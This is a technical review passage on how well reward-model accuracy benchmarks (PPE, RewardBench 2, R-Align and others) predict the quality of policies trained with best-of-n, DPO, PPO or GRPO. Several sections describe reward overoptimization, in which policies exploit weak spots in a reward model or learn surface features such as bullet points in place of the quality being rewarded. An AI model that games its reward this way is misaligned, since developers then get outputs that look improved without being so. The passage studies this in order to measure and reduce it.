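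Accuracy within a subject predicted best-of-n results in that subject much better than PPO results. For maths, the correlation was 0.61 with the best-of-n result and 0.15 with the PPO result. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so an error on one kind of prompt may affect answers to another.

Reward models with similar accuracy could also differ in how badly they overoptimised. Scores from the judge trained on unaltered labels hardly fell as best-of-n selection grew stronger, but scores from the judge trained with 15% of labels reversed eventually fell for nearly all the other models. The noise formula can't explain this difference, and accuracy did little to predict it.

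### Policies that people judged

Frick and colleagues replaced the simulated judge with people. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), combines 16,038 choices that 6,120 people made between chatbots' answers in Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts that have 32 answers each, which a program marks right or wrong. To see which results on these tests matter, the researchers trained nine policies, each with a different reward model, and put them in the Arena.

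All nine policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. Each reward model's highest-scored answer became the chosen answer, and one at a random position in its ranking became the rejected answer. The researchers trained a copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs by DPO. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer.

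| Reward model used in training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting policy) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

The scores work like Elo ratings, with a margin of error of about ten points. The best policy's lead of 38 points over the starting policy means that people would prefer it about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that the votes could detect, and one of those four was by far the largest. (Some of the researchers had also worked on Athene, but the voters didn't know which policies it had trained.)

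Accuracy on the human choices best predicted these scores. How closely a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matched people's ranking, measured by Spearman and Kendall correlations, had almost no relation to the scores. This fits the difference between segment-level and system-level tests, since training uses the reward model's scores for single answers.

A reward model's accuracy in its worst category predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. That is plausible in general, but the policy had little chance to find weak areas here because the reward models scored only the starting policy's answers.

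The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77 between its evaluations and the Arena scores. With nine reward models, the 95% interval around that figure is about 0.2 to 0.95. The paper also compares many measures and categories, and the highest of many correlations tends to be lower on new data. Most of the training prompts, the test pairs and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, which gives this test an advantage over tests built from other sources.

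RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the outcome. The models tested were popular, high-scoring ones from RewardBench's leaderboard, so their scores differed little. The result is a good reason not to choose between leading reward models by their RewardBench scores, but it doesn't show that models with low scores would have done better.

The experiment also did not test reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores new answers as the policy changes. But DPO can also lead to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, for DPO and similar methods, win rates judged by GPT-4 follow the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, even though these methods train no separate reward model.

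### When a perfect ranking trains slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Suppose a policy writes one of three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time, and their true values are 1, 0 and −1. Reward model A ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Reward model B ranks the third answer above the second, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%.

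| | True value | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Fair answer | 0 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Bad answer | −1 | 0.49 | 0 |

The basic reinforcement learning update raises or lowers the log-probability of each answer, up to a shared constant, by

step size × probability × (score − average score)

With a step size of 1, one update with model B raises the probability of the good answer from 33.3% to 44.8% and the average true value from 0 to 0.127. One update with model A raises them to only 33.4% and 0.002. It takes about a hundred updates with model A to make the good answer as likely as one update with model B does, although by then the bad answer has also become less likely than the fair one.

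Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. The time a policy needs to reach a given improvement depends on the variance of the scores over the answers it actually writes. This time grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance, so dividing the variance by a thousand multiplies the lower limit on the time by ten.

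In the example, multiplying A's scores by a hundred would solve the problem. Some algorithms similarly divide the scores in each group of answers by their spread. The problem is harder to fix when a reward model uses most of its range on answers the policy rarely produces, because putting reward models on a common scale doesn't widen the gaps between the scores of likely answers. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, and report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, which rescales scores within groups.

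The main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, and treated ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. The reward models differed in the share of their training pairs that came from the policy's own answers rather than from other models. Another reward model ranked answers perfectly because it used ArmoRM's scores, squeezed closer together.

| Reward model | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
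|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A reward model that ranked answers perfectly but scored them close together raised the true score more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one of the less accurate models even outperformed ArmoRM, the model whose scores were used as the true score. With longer training, however, the true score levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

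After one pass through the prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true score, while accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the inclusion of a perfectly accurate model designed to improve the policy slowly, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given true score with less drift from the starting policy.

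The model in the third row of the table is the most accurate of the three trained models on UltraFeedback's answers and the least accurate on the policy's. Reward models like this one led to poor results and tended to cause overoptimization, so a developer who measured accuracy only on a public benchmark would have picked the wrong model.

When researchers trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model also depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, was the one whose scores varied most for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most. That gain did not carry over to the true score because the reward model was too inaccurate.

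None of this applies to best-of-n, where a reward model with a perfect ranking can't be improved on.

### Best-of-16 and PPO compared

Malik and colleagues tested both uses with reward models they had scored on RewardBench 2. For best-of-n, the chatbot Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result across the seven tests was 0.87. Scores on the factuality part of RewardBench 2 were the most predictive, and scores on the maths part were especially predictive of maths and coding results.

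With this many reward models, sampling error alone would leave the correlation between about 0.82 and 0.91. The models also vary widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among the best models alone. Most of the seven tests, like RewardBench 2 itself, have correct answers, so the result is better evidence about how well reward models pick correct answers than about how well they pick the ones people like.

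For reinforcement learning, the same chatbot was trained by PPO with each of 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, while a version trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but all those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 brought the chatbot to about the same level as DPO.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than this. The largest drop came when the reward model and the policy had different origins, even closely related ones, such as a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and a policy from the Tulu line. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO, as with a model trained only on Skywork's data. Weakening the penalty for drift did not close the gap.

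Malik and colleagues recommend that, instead of downloading a high-scoring reward model, developers use the same data and methods to train their own, starting from a model related to their own policy. They had to leave out reward models that split text into tokens differently from the policy, so they didn't test more distantly related models.

The reported results are for the best intermediate version of each policy across a variety of settings. They show how good a policy can become when developers know when to stop training, but they leave out any later decline. Two reward models with equal results could still differ in how much warning developers get before the answers get worse.

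Best-of-n is less demanding for a reward model than reinforcement learning. Its candidates always come from the same policy, so developers can test the reward model on the kind of answers it will have to rank. Picking from only 16 candidates also limits how far the chosen answers can drift from the policy's typical ones. In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers move away from the reward model's training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a change from interpolation to extrapolation, since the reward model must increasingly score answers unlike those it was trained on.

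### Errors that do no harm

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong order equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that in reinforcement learning some errors do nothing and others help. They use an example with true rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. Suppose the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise. The update rule from the earlier example gives these pushes:

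| Answer | Probability | Push with the true rewards | Push if the mediocre answer scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 30% | +0.372 | −0.006 |
| Bad | 69% | −0.386 | −0.014 |

With the true rewards, training reinforces the mediocre answer 26 times as strongly as the best one, because the policy writes the mediocre one more often. The policy soon writes almost nothing else. Its average reward is then close to 0.8, so the best answer, which it rarely writes, offers only a small advantage. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, training reinforces only the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time.

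The same error would hurt best-of-4. The best answer appears in only 4% of sets of four, and in most sets a mediocre answer is the best one available. A reward model that scored mediocre answers as low as bad ones would often select a bad one.

Researchers observed the stalling in a real language model when they used rule-based rewards to train a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, one much easier for it than the other. The model could learn only the easy instruction when each earned half a point, but could learn both when only complete success was rewarded. This didn't happen with every pair of instructions, and some models learned both quickly from partial rewards.

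Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy for reward models. It does not count a wrong order as an error when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt, since training will then generally make those answers less likely anyway. Suppose the policy's answers average 0.5. If a reward model gives the chosen answer 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3, the error is not counted. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.9, it is counted, because training will make the rejected answer more likely.

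They tested the measure with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true scores. It usually predicted the gain in true score better than plain accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually led to a smaller loss in true score. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

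The measure can also miss almost all ranking errors if the test answers come from weaker chatbots than the policy, because most of those answers may score below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues conclude that evaluating reward models well may require more than adjustments to accuracy.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, and reinforcement learning may then reward the bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were almost identical on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human choices. The researchers used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept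 improving on tests of reasoning, coding and general conversation, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

To find out why, they had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' written reasons with reference explanations. In one example, someone asks for support after a presentation goes badly. Both the judge and the reference prefer the more sympathetic reply, but the judge's stated reason is that it has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, the reasons failed the comparison in 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's. A policy trained with a judge that rewards bullet points can learn to add them without becoming more sympathetic.

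Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if the reasons matched too. Across the judges they had used for training, this stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' average results, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

Much of that contrast comes from the single collapse. The paper lists results for six other judges, and for those alone the correlations are as follows:

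| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy | Verdict and reasons both right |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human choices | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The stricter score still does better, but ordinary accuracy is also useful. The comparison covers only six judges, and the researchers had trained two of them specifically to give reasons that matched the references. Those two produced the best policies of their size. The larger one raised the policy's average from 53.9 to 61.7, while a judge trained only to reach the right verdict raised it to 59.4.

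Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and compared the judges' reasons with them, so a judge whose reasons resemble Gemini's has an advantage. There may be several good reasons to prefer an answer, and a judge's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict.

A scalar reward model outputs a score without reasons that developers could check, so they can only infer what affects the score by changing one feature of an answer at a time, as *RM-Bench* does with style. A scalar model that relied on bullet points to score answers could match people's choices on ordinary pairs of answers as often as RRM-32B did, and developers might not notice the problem until they had trained a policy with it.
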